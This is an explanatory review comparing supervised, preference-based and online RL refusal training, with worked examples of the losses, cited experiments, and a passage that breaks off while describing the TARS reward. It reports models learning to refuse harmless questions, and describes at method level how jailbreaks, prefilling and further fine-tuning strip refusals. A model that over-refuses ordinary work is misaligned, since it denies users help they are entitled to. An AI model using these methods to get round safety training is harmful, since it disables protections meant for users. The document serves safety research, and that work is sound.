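# Comparing supervised, preference-based and online reinforcement safety training from one starting model

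## Three ways to train refusal, and how they are compared

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline requests for harmful help, such as instructions for a fraud or a weapon, while still answering ordinary ones. Developers mostly use three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates refusals that someone else wrote. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of responses, one better and one worse. In online reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own responses and a reward function scores them. Any of these methods can produce a model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request. It is much less clear whether the refusals hold equally well when a user disguises the request, writes the start of the model's answer, or retrains the weights. Researchers test this by training copies of one model with different methods and attacking every copy in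 the same way.

### From text predictor to refusing model

A pretrained base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given a harmful question, it continues as its training text might have, sometimes with an answer and sometimes with a refusal. Refusal training therefore moves probability between responses the model could already produce. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) took three such models and, before training them, tested them on 420 harmful prompts, most of them disguised. Gemma-2-9B fulfilled 72.1% of the prompts and Qwen3-8B fulfilled 33.3%.

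A model with weights θ assigns a probability π_θ(y | x) to each response y to a prompt x. This is the product of the probabilities of each token y_t given the prompt and the preceding tokens y_<t. Every method changes θ to make refusals more probable on harmful prompts. The methods differ in whose responses they train on and in how much each response changes θ.

To illustrate all three methods, suppose we sample a model eight times on one harmful prompt, and it refuses twice and complies six times.

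**Supervised fine-tuning.** The SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here 𝒟 is the dataset of prompts with written responses, 𝔼 is the average over it, and |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Minimizing the loss raises the probability of each written token, given the written tokens before it. In the example, a person or a stronger model writes a refusal, and training gives every token in it the same weight. Training does not use the model's eight samples. The compliant answers lose probability only because probabilities must sum to one.

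**Direct preference optimization.** Preference training needs two responses to the same prompt, a preferred one y_w and a rejected one y_l. Older pipelines first fitted a reward model to many such comparisons and then ran RL against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one loss can replace both steps. They started from the goal that the RL pipelines already had, which is to maximize a reward r(x, y) minus β times the KL divergence (a measure of how far one model's output distribution lies from another's) between the trained model and a frozen reference model π_ref. The best possible policy for that goal has a known form:

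$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The term Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. It runs over every possible response, so it is very expensive even to estimate. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π_r / π_ref) + β log Z(x). The usual model of human preferences, due to Bradley and Terry, puts the chance that y_w beats y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function. Only the difference of the two rewards matters there, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

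$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l))\big)\Big],\qquad h_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The dataset 𝒟 now holds prompts, each with a pair of responses. The term h_θ(y) is the trained model's log-probability for response y minus the reference model's, and β sets how strongly training keeps the trained model close to the reference model.

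In the example, DPO can take one of the two refusals as y_w and one of the six compliant answers as y_l, which gives twelve possible pairs. Before the first update, the trained model equals the reference, h is zero for both responses, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the refusal by 2 and lowers that of the compliant answer by 3, the quantity inside σ becomes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the loss drops to about 0.47. The loss would be the same if the refusal's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the compliant answer's by 6. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, it can fall even as the preferred refusal becomes less likely. Some variants add an SFT term on the preferred response, which helps counteract this.

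Rafailov and colleagues point out that the gradient of this loss is also weighted by σ(rejected response's implied reward − preferred response's implied reward). In the example, this weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.38 when the gap reaches 0.5. Pairs that the model already orders correctly therefore count for less as the gap grows, whereas SFT gives a refusal the same weight however well the model has learned it.

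**Online RL with GRPO.** Online RL does away with the fixed set of responses. The current model writes several, a reward function scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To judge whether a score is high, the algorithm needs a baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm, trains a second network for this, typically about as large as the model itself. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, uses the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt instead. Training maximizes

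$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\underset{i\le G}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\,\underset{t\le |y_i|}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\,u_{i,t}\Big]$$

$$u_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

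- G is the number of responses in the group, y_i is the i-th of them, y_i,t is its t-th token and r_i is its reward. The average 𝔼 runs over prompts and over the groups sampled for them.
- u_i,t is what one token contributes. The objective averages it over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in the group.
- π_old is the snapshot of the model that wrote the group, and ρ_i,t is the factor by which the token's probability has changed since then.
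- A_i is the advantage, the reward's distance from the group mean in standard deviations. Every token of a response shares it.
- ε limits how much one batch of samples can move the model. Once ρ has risen above 1 + ε on a response with a positive advantage, or fallen below 1 − ε on one with a negative advantage, the clipped term takes over and the push stops.
- D_KL is the KL divergence from the reference model, and β is its price.

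If each refusal scores 1 and each compliant answer scores 0, the mean of the eight scores is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each refusal therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each compliant answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The two refusals get a strong push up, the six compliant answers get a weaker push down, and the eight advantages sum to zero. The standard deviation here is calculated by dividing by the group size, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Software that divides by the group size minus one would give +1.62 and −0.54, which is not a meaningful difference.

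Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of making advantages larger in magnitude on prompts where nearly all the samples agree, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. If the same model later refuses seven times in eight, each refusal gets an advantage of only +0.38, and the one compliant answer gets −2.65.

*DeepSeekMath* puts all these methods into one frame. Each update is an average over responses of the gradient of their log-probability, multiplied by a coefficient, and the methods differ in where the responses come from and in what sets the coefficient. The frame has room for a further method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples from the model, keeps the responses that pass a check, and runs ordinary SFT on those. For the example, it comes out like this:

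| Method | Responses it learns from | Push on each response |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | One refusal by an outside author | Up, weight 1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The two sampled refusals | Up, weight 1; compliant answers ignored |
| DPO | One refusal paired with one compliant answer | Equal and opposite, shrinking as the gap grows |
| GRPO | All eight samples with their scores | +1.73 per refusal, −0.58 per compliant answer |

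### The tests and the two rates

The experiments repeatedly test models with jailbreaks, which are prompts built to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, for instance by presenting it as role-play or encoding it. Some evaluations use a fixed list of jailbreaks. Others run a separate search against each model. The search procedure is the same for every model, but the prompts it produces differ, so it can find weaknesses specific to one training method.

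In prefilling, the evaluator leaves the prompt unchanged and fixes the first tokens of the response, so the model must continue from an opening that already agrees to help. This directly tests for shallow alignment, meaning safety training whose effect is concentrated in the first few tokens.

The last test checks whether refusals survive changes to the model's weights. The evaluator trains the finished model further and then repeats the harmful requests. This extra training can remove refusals whether the data is harmful, as an attacker's would be, or benign, as a company's would be when it adapts a model to its own documents.

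All of these are scored by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled according to a judge, which is usually another model. A lower ASR is safer. Some papers report the complement. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) gives a defense success rate, so its 90% is an ASR of 10%.

A model can get a perfect ASR of zero by refusing everything. When Kim and colleagues rewarded safety only on harmful prompts during training, the reward soon stopped rising, the responses got shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless questions too. Experimenters therefore also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. They commonly measure it with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous.

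When one model is safer and the other answers more harmless requests, a single pair of rates does not show which training method is better, because the developer may have tuned one model to be more cautious. Kim and colleagues therefore trained five models with each method, varying the share of harmful prompts in the mix from 10% to 90%, and compared the resulting curves. A method is better if its curve lies above the other's, meaning that its models answer more harmless requests at the same level of safety. This requires five times as many training runs, but the result no longer depends on how cautious the experimenter chose to make each model.

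### What a controlled comparison holds fixed

If two models trained by different methods differ in ASR, the method is only one possible cause. A controlled comparison rules out others by holding constant the starting checkpoint, the training prompts, the compute, the quality of the hyperparameter tuning and the judge. This is hard to do, and the two studies already introduced both have gaps despite their careful controls.

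Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, each with three offline methods:

- plain SFT;
- reasoning-augmented SFT, in which a chain of reasoning about whether the request is safe comes before the response;
- odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which stands in for preference training. ORPO joins a supervised term to a preference term based on odds ratios, as *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) summarizes it.

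The SFT and ORPO arms trained on different data, although the team describes the base model, data and hyperparameters as fixed so that only the objective varies. The two SFT arms shared 16,000 harmless prompts from the Alpaca instruction set and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs a rejected response for every prompt, and the shared set had none. The team therefore trained the ORPO arm on a different set of 11,179 prompts, which it built by matching the 4,000 BeaverTails prompts to the original BeaverTails data. Any difference in results between SFT and ORPO in this study is therefore partly due to the different datasets.

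A less obvious problem is that using the same hyperparameters for every method may handicap one of them, because the best learning rate for one loss can be far from the best for another. Nguyen and colleagues gave every method the same learning rate, 10⁻⁵, and the same batch size and number of passes over the data. Kim and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁵ for their initial SFT stage and 10⁻⁶ for RL, a thirtyfold difference. Tuning each method separately with equal effort is fairer but requires more training runs. A study with shared settings provides weaker evidence for ranking the methods than it appears to.

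Compute is hard even to define in these comparisons. Kim and colleagues gave each method eight responses per prompt. SFT used eight written traces, a DPO variant with an added SFT term used eight ranked responses forming four pairs, and GRPO used eight fresh samples. But the GRPO run made three passes over its prompts and sampled new responses each time, so it used 24 different responses per prompt. Repeated passes over a fixed dataset would reuse the same eight.

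The choice of judge can matter more than anything else on the list. Nguyen and colleagues measured over-refusal by searching responses for stock refusal phrases, then checked what LlamaGuard-3, the safety classifier they used for ASR, would have reported. For Gemma-2-9B after SFT, the phrase search gave an over-refusal rate of 36.0% and the classifier gave 0.0%, because the classifier looks for harmful content and refusals contain none. They were right to measure ASR and over-refusal with separate instruments, but anyone comparing over-refusal figures from two papers should first check how each paper counted refusals.

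### Why online RL cannot share its responses

There is one more thing that an experimenter would like to hold fixed, the responses that the model trains on. Between offline methods this is possible, at least in principle. One can take a set of preference pairs, run DPO on the pairs and SFT on the preferred halves, and know that both models saw the same refusals. (DPO still sees the rejected halves as well, but that is what makes it DPO.)

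Online RL cannot be trained on the same fixed set of responses as the other methods. The model generates its own responses during training, and each update changes the model, so later responses depend on all the earlier updates. An experimenter could record these responses and train another method on them, but that method would then be learning from the output of a different training run. Fixing the responses before the RL run would mean that it was no longer online. The experimenter can therefore match only the prompts, the number of responses and the function that scores them.

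Nguyen and colleagues left online methods out of their study because, they argued, the loop of generating data and updating on rewards would confound a comparison of matched objectives. The decision is defensible, but it means their study provides no evidence about the method that differs most from SFT. The methods they did include were still not fully matched, because they trained the reasoning-augmented arm on chains of reasoning generated with GPT-4o, which the plain SFT arm did not receive.

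Kim and colleagues did the opposite, including online RL and letting the responses differ. They trained the SFT arm on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, and the RL arm on its own attempts. If RL comes out ahead, the experiment can't show whether the objective is the cause or whether a model with 1.5 billion parameters learns better from text it might have written itself than from a larger model's text.

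*DeepSeekMath* comes closer to separating the effect of the response source from that of the objective, although it tests mathematics rather than refusal. It compared ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples responses once from the initial SFT model, with an online version that uses the same loss but resamples from the model as it trains. The two performed about equally early in training, and later the online version pulled clearly ahead on two benchmarks. GRPO beat the online version, and this second gap comes from how the methods weight responses, because both learned from their own current samples. So at least in that setting, the response source and the objective each made a difference. An analogous safety experiment would train one arm by SFT on refusals sampled from the current model and another by GRPO, with the same scorer for both.

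### Where training starts

Training from "the same starting checkpoint" can mean two rather different experiments. One starts from a pretrained base model, and the other starts from an instruction-tuned model that has already had its developer's safety training and refuses most plainly worded harmful requests.

When training starts from a base model, any refusal beyond the model's raw tendencies comes from the method under test. Nguyen and colleagues chose base models, and Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B fit that description, but Qwen3-8B is doubtful. The paper counts it among the base models but also calls it a reasoning model, and the team had to switch its thinking mode on for one arm and off for the others, as with a model that has already been post-trained. Its low initial ASR of 33.3% and its initial over-refusal rate of 17.2%, compared with 0.4% for Gemma, would also fit a post-trained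 model.

Starting from a base model also makes it hard to compare the methods in pure form. Rafailov and colleagues start DPO from an SFT model when one is available, and otherwise recommend first fitting a reference model to the preferred responses. An experiment that reports "SFT against DPO" therefore usually compares SFT with SFT followed by DPO. ORPO avoids the extra stage because its loss includes a supervised term. Online RL depends even more on the starting point, since it can only strengthen refusals that the model already produces. If a base model refuses a prompt one time in a hundred, a group of eight samples will contain a refusal only about 8% of the time. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that a group whose scores are all equal has zero advantages, so it contributes only the KL term to the update.

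Starting from an instruction-tuned model solves the practical problem but makes it harder to tell how much of the final refusal behavior comes from the method being tested. Kim and colleagues began with Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct and first gave it a light round of SFT on about 3,600 reasoning traces. Their SFT, DPO and reasoning RL arms all continued from the resulting checkpoint, while a further RL arm, without reasoning, had its own first round that used only the answers. All of these models inherit whatever Qwen's developers had already taught about refusing, by methods the experiment does not control. Such a study therefore measures how well each method improves or preserves existing refusal behavior, not how well it creates refusal in a model that had little of it. The first measurement may well be more useful to a company adapting a released model.

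## Three views on whether the training method matters

Suppose an experimenter trains three copies of one model to refuse equally often, one by SFT, one by DPO and one by online RL. Researchers disagree about what would happen if someone then attacked the copies or trained them further.

- On the **on-policy view**, the RL copy keeps its refusals longest, because it learned from its own responses.
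- On the **SFT-first view**, the supervised stage supplies most of the safety, and later stages add little.
- On the **data view**, the objective matters less than what the training responses contain, which of their tokens teach refusal and how long training lasts. All three copies will lose their refusals to someone determined to remove them.

Hardly anyone defends any of these views without qualification, and the papers that support the on-policy view also contain some of the best evidence for the data view.

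### The on-policy view: RL moves the model less

The on-policy view draws on research into catastrophic forgetting, the loss of older abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, once with SFT and once with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They left out the KL penalty, which is designed to keep RL models near their starting point. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, which cover abilities such as general knowledge, instruction following and coding, but not refusal.

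The researchers trained dozens of models with different hyperparameters for both methods and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach, so the comparison doesn't depend on both using the same settings. As the RL models improved on the new task, their scores on older tasks hardly changed. The SFT models improved on the new task only by losing older abilities, most sharply in mathematics. The source of the training data remains a confound, because the SFT models learned mathematics from DeepSeek-R1's answers and chemistry from GPT-4o's.

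Shenfeld and colleagues explain the gap by noting that many policies can solve the same task. RL samples from the current model, so it can only reweight responses that the model already gives with some probability. It therefore tends to end at a solution with a small KL divergence from the starting model. SFT instead pulls the model toward whatever the annotator wrote, however unusual that is for the model.

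A small example shows what this means for refusal. Take the model from the previous section, which refuses a harmful prompt a quarter of the time, and suppose that 20% of its responses are short refusals, 5% are long refusals and 75% comply. RL rewards both kinds of refusal equally and raises them in proportion. The SFT dataset contains only long refusals. Both trained models end up refusing 99% of the time:

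| Model | Short refusal | Long refusal | Compliance | KL(trained ‖ start) | KL(start ‖ trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| After RL | 0.792 | 0.198 | 0.01 | 1.32 | 2.89 |
| After SFT | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.84 | 3.69 |

The fifth column measures how far training moved each model from the starting model. It is the sum of p ln(p/q) over the three kinds of response, where p is the trained probability and q is the starting probability. For the RL model this is 0.792 ln(0.792/0.20) + 0.198 ln(0.198/0.05) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.75), or about 1.32. The SFT and RL models have the same ASR, but by this measure SFT moved the model more than twice as far as RL did.

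Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version for a simplified setting. With a reward of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to

$$\pi^{\dagger}=\arg\min_{\pi\in P^*\cap\Pi} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where π₀ is the starting policy, P* is the set of policies that always earn the reward and Π is the set that the model can represent. The reason is that each update aims at the current distribution with the unrewarded responses cut out and the rest scaled up, and no other fully rewarded distribution is closer. In the example, a model that always refuses must be at least −ln 0.25 = 1.39 away from the start, and one that gives only long refusals is −ln 0.05 = 3.00 away. The proof needs a geometric condition on Π that neural networks generally don't meet, as the authors acknowledge, so it explains a tendency and doesn't guarantee the result.

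A toy task for a small image network tested whether KL divergence predicts forgetting. The network had to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so many labelings were equally correct. Forgetting was measured by how much worse the network became at classifying clothes. A quadratic curve in KL(start ‖ trained) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. KL(trained ‖ start), the direction in the theorem, explained 93%, while no measure of weight change explained more than 58%. In the language models, the curve in KL(start ‖ trained) explained 71%.

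Two further results trace the difference in forgetting to the responses used in training. When the team computed the correct labeling closest to the original network and ran ordinary SFT on it, the network forgot less than under RL. The team also compared four objectives on the chemistry task. GRPO and an RL variant that reinforces only correct answers, both of which learn from current samples, caused less forgetting than SFT and SimPO, an offline preference method related to DPO. Training on negative examples made little difference. If that carries over to safety, DPO on a fixed dataset should behave more like SFT than like RL.

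Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks and measured the gain on that task and the average drop on others. For SFT they used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In percentage points, the gains and drops for the larger models were:

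| Task trained on | Model | SFT, gain / drop | GRPO, gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Instruction following | Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| General knowledge | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| General knowledge | Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
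| Arithmetic | Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

A negative drop means a slight improvement. Removing GRPO's KL penalty changed little, except for the Llama models on instruction following. REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm without GRPO's advantage estimate, generally learned less but also kept forgetting low. These results left on-policy data as the main explanation for the low forgetting. SFT on answers sampled once from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but resampling at the start of every epoch reduced it to little or none.

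The two teams disagree about KL. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. When they trained a small Qwen model on general knowledge, SFT on its own initial answers gave a KL of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points, while SFT on a larger model's answers gave a KL of 9.2 and a smaller drop of 11.9. In a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, they found that RL began to cause forgetting when the target lay far from what the model already produced. This could matter for safety training that starts from a base model that almost never refuses, since refusals would be far from its usual answers.

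*Beyond SFT* (2025) argues that RL safety training gives reasoning models a better balance of safety and reasoning than SFT does, while needing less data and no high-quality reference responses.

### Forgetting less is not the same as being harder to remove

The forgetting experiments measure how many of the starting model's abilities survive safety training. Safety is durable to the extent that the refusals learned in that training survive when someone else trains the model further. Neither team instilled a behavior by each method and then tried to train it away, so neither tested the claim that RL makes safety last.

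The inference is still plausible. Shenfeld and colleagues cite earlier studies in which RL-trained models generalized better beyond their training data than SFT-trained ones, and a behavior that generalizes widely might also be harder to remove. That is a reason to run the experiment, but the result could go either way. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes a test with the stages in the right order, safety training and then fine-tuning, but it studies distillation (training one model to reproduce another's behavior) and doesn't compare RL with SFT. The experimenters first transfer safety from one model to another by on-policy distillation, then fine-tune the recipient on mathematics problems. In a further test, they replace some of the problems with unsafe question-and-answer pairs and keep the total number fixed.

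Chen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about π₂. Their starting models had already been through a developer's post-training, and the tasks on which they measured forgetting included two safety datasets. The low average drop under GRPO suggests that existing refusals survive later RL better than later SFT, although the average does not show the loss on the safety datasets separately. The experiment varied the method of the *later* training. A company that wants to keep a model's refusals could therefore adapt the model with RL, but this offers no protection against an attacker, who will choose SFT.

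Low KL could even mean that the new behavior is easy to reverse, though this is an argument and not a finding. If RL leaves a model close to π₀, and π₀ complied with three in four harmful prompts, then an attacker may have less to undo. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, on random Wikipedia paragraphs, the RL model's internal representations kept a similarity of 0.94 to the original model's, compared with 0.56 for the SFT model. Training that changes the representations so little may also leave intact whatever produced the harmful answers.

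The numerical example shows a weakness in this argument. Both trained models comply 1% of the time, and their KL divergences differ only because they word their refusals differently. An attacker has to raise the probability of compliance from 1% in either case. How quickly it rises depends on how the weights respond to further updates, which the KL divergence between outputs does not measure.

Two studies bear on the question more directly, but they suggest different answers. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that safety responses far from a model's existing language distribution are brittle and easily overwritten by later training, while closer ones last better. That fits the on-policy view. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant called FRPO, which looks for solutions whose reward stays high when the weights change.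 Mistral and Qwen models trained with the two methods did equally well on safety at first, but FRPO preserved more of the safety reward after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Letting FRPO move the model further from its starting point made its safety *more* durable. This might not hold for ordinary GRPO, since it does not look for such solutions. Still, two models trained with online RL can have the same measured safety but differ in how long it lasts.

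*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a theoretical model with an old mode and a new one. It finds that SFT on new data alone drives the old mode's weight to zero, while RL with a KL penalty preserves it. Part of this difference comes from the setup, because the RL target explicitly includes the old behavior and the SFT target does not. Mixing some old examples into the SFT data prevents the collapse, and purely on-policy training can also lose the old mode once it becomes so rare that a batch contains no samples of it. In safety training, the old behavior includes both useful abilities and compliance with harmful prompts that the training never covered, so a method that leaves old behavior alone may preserve both.

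*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) ranks RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) above full SFT, and full SFT above SFT with LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. This ranking adds no evidence that refusals trained by RL last longer. It is advice to researchers on which setup to use in experiments, given in an appendix whose answers the paper describes as personal opinion. The appendix states that RLHF has shown its superiority over SFT, but gives no citation or experiment. Its RLHF category also includes DPO, which is offline. The fine-tuning results in the paper compare an SFT-aligned Llama 2 model with an unaligned one and include no model trained with RLHF.

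### The SFT-first view: little left for later stages to do

One argument for the SFT-first view is that successful SFT leaves online RL with little to learn from. Developers usually run SFT first, because online RL needs some refusals to strengthen. Suppose an SFT model refuses a certain kind of harmful prompt 99% of the time. The chance that a group of eight samples contains only refusals is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. Such a group has no differences in reward, so it teaches the model nothing more about refusing.

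*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) cites a finding that many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining plus SFT, with little from later RL. This fits the SFT-first view, though the simple form of that view leaves out pretraining's contribution.

Later RL can also reduce safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes agents that handle requests for medication refills. These agents learn to follow a safety procedure rather than to refuse harmful requests, so the comparison is only an analogy. After SFT, the agent asked an average of 2.8 questions per case and scored +0.195 on high-risk cases. After GRPO, it asked 1.3 questions and scored +0.032. A variant that assigns credit differently still scored well at an early checkpoint but ended at +0.043. Total reward rose throughout because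 it still favored efficiency after the agent had learned the procedure.

The clinical result therefore partly reflects what the experimenters chose to reward. Rewarding refusal directly is different from running RL for mathematics or efficiency and hoping that the earlier safety training survives. The headroom argument also depends heavily on the prompts. If the SFT model complies with half of a set of disguised requests, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will have identical scores, and GRPO has plenty to learn from. The argument also doesn't apply to DPO, because every DPO pair has the same weight of 0.5 at the first update, regardless of how often the model already refuses.

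SFT could supply nearly all of a model's refusals on plainly worded requests while RL supplies much of its resistance to jailbreaks. A single average over both kinds of prompt would hide this difference. Even if SFT supplies most of the safety, it may not last. *Shared SFT Lessons* itself reports that later SFT on benign data can erase a trained behavior.

### The data view: responses, tokens and training amount

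Supporters of the data view can cite the experiments behind the on-policy view. Shenfeld and colleagues made SFT forget less than RL by changing only the labels, and Chen and colleagues nearly closed the gap by resampling the responses each epoch. Both kept the SFT loss function unchanged. If the right data gives SFT the same advantage as RL, the objective was not the source of that advantage.

How well the data suits the model also matters in other experiments. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports on two models trained by SFT on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B. The Gemma model forgot much more broadly than the Qwen model, whose own outputs were presumably more like the demonstrations. The Qwen SFT model even beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science benchmark outside its training domain. *Beyond SFT* reports a similar pattern for safety. SFT on STAR-1, a safety dataset,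 helped a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 more than it helped IBM's Granite, and a check of the dataset's least likely tokens showed that STAR-1 matched the DeepSeek-derived model more closely. Two other safety datasets left reasoning scores far below those of the original model. *Beyond SFT* presents these uneven results as a reason to use RL, but they could equally mean that SFT needs better-matched data.

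Data can also affect durability, even without a change of training objective. In the SFT experiments of *Shared SFT Lessons*, a trained behavior survived later training better when the data also included outputs from the model being trained. Midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training, helped as well. Huang and colleagues describe a study by Hsiung which found that safeguards are more fragile when the safety data closely resembles the data in later fine-tuning.

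On the data view, it also matters which tokens the training covers. Huang and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues showing that the first few tokens of a response largely determine whether it is safe. Online RL doesn't automatically extend training past those tokens. Once a model reliably refuses from its first word, it no longer samples compliant openings, so it gets no practice at recovering from them. SFT on ordinary refusals has the same gap. With either method, an experimenter can fill the gap by including responses that begin to comply and then refuse.

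The amount of training complicates every comparison, because an SFT model can look better or worse than an RL model depending on when the experimenter stops training. Chen and colleagues found that SFT models trained at a low learning rate forgot less than those trained at a higher rate, but did not match them on the new task even after ten epochs.

Evidence from more than one training method supports the claim that all refusals are removable. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on data containing harmful examples and found that SFT had made it only slightly more resistant than the unaligned version. The resistance failed when the harmful share was high enough. They also cite Zhan and colleagues, who removed GPT-4's RLHF protections by fine-tuning. Neither result shows that the methods fail equally fast. Refusals that take ten times as much data to remove are still removable, but the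 difference would matter to a company that fine-tunes on a small amount of harmless data.

### Observations that separate the views

| Observation | On-policy view | SFT-first view | Data view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further fine-tuning of equally safe copies | The RL copy loses fewer refusals | Copies that share an SFT stage lose refusals at similar rates | Losses depend on the safety data and the amount of training |
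| ASR after each stage of a pipeline | An RL stage that rewards safety lowers ASR further, mainly on jailbreaks | Nearly all of the fall comes by the end of SFT | The fall comes at whichever stage has the most useful safety data |
| Prefilling | The RL copy recovers more often | Later stages change little | Copies recover if their training covered later tokens |
| Repetition with other data, base models and seeds | RL stays ahead | SFT still supplies most of the safety | The ranking of methods changes |

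Further fine-tuning is the most direct test of the on-policy view, provided that the copies start with the same ASR. Suppose fine-tuning raises an SFT model's ASR from 10% to 50% and an RL model's from 2% to 42%. The RL model is still safer, but both ASRs rose by 40 percentage points, so the result does not show that RL refusals are more durable. The copies should also start with similar over-refusal, because a model that refuses almost everything can lose many refusals before its ASR rises.

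The on-policy and data views are hardest to tell apart, because both attribute RL's advantage to the responses it learns from. They differ on whether those responses have to be freshly sampled. Shenfeld and colleagues beat RL by training on computed labels that were fixed beforehand, which suggests that a well-chosen static dataset is enough. But Chen and colleagues found that static samples from the starting model were not enough, even after discarding the incorrect ones. An experimenter could test this for safety by adding a third model to the comparison proposed in the previous section, GRPO against SFT on freshly sampled refusals. The third model would be trained by SFT on a fixed set of refusals close to those it would write itself, and all three would then go through the same further fine-tuning. If the third model does as well as the other two, a developer could get the durability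 of RL with roughly the compute of SFT.

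## Jailbreak tests that include online reinforcement learning

Kim and colleagues, whose design was an example in the first section, ran a jailbreak comparison that includes all three methods. Their online RL recipe, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), trains a model to reason about whether a request is safe before answering it. TARS performed best, but it is hard to tell how much of its advantage came from online RL, because the arms also differed in their teachers and learning rates.

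### Four training runs in TARS

All four arms began with Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct and trained on the same prompts:

| Arm | Responses it learned from | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT with reasoning | Eight reasoning traces and answers per prompt from DeepSeek-R1 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| DPO with reasoning | Four ranked pairs per prompt from a fixed set of eight responses | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GRPO with reasoning (TARS) | Its own reasoning and answers, eight at a time | 10⁻⁶ |
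| GRPO without reasoning | Its own answers, eight at a time | 10⁻⁶ |

The reward for GRPO depends on whether the prompt is harmful. For a harmful prompt, a moderation service scores the answer from 0 to 1 in several categories, such as hate and violence. If m is the highest of these scores, the reward is

$$r_s=\begin{cases}1, & m<0.1\\ 1-m, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

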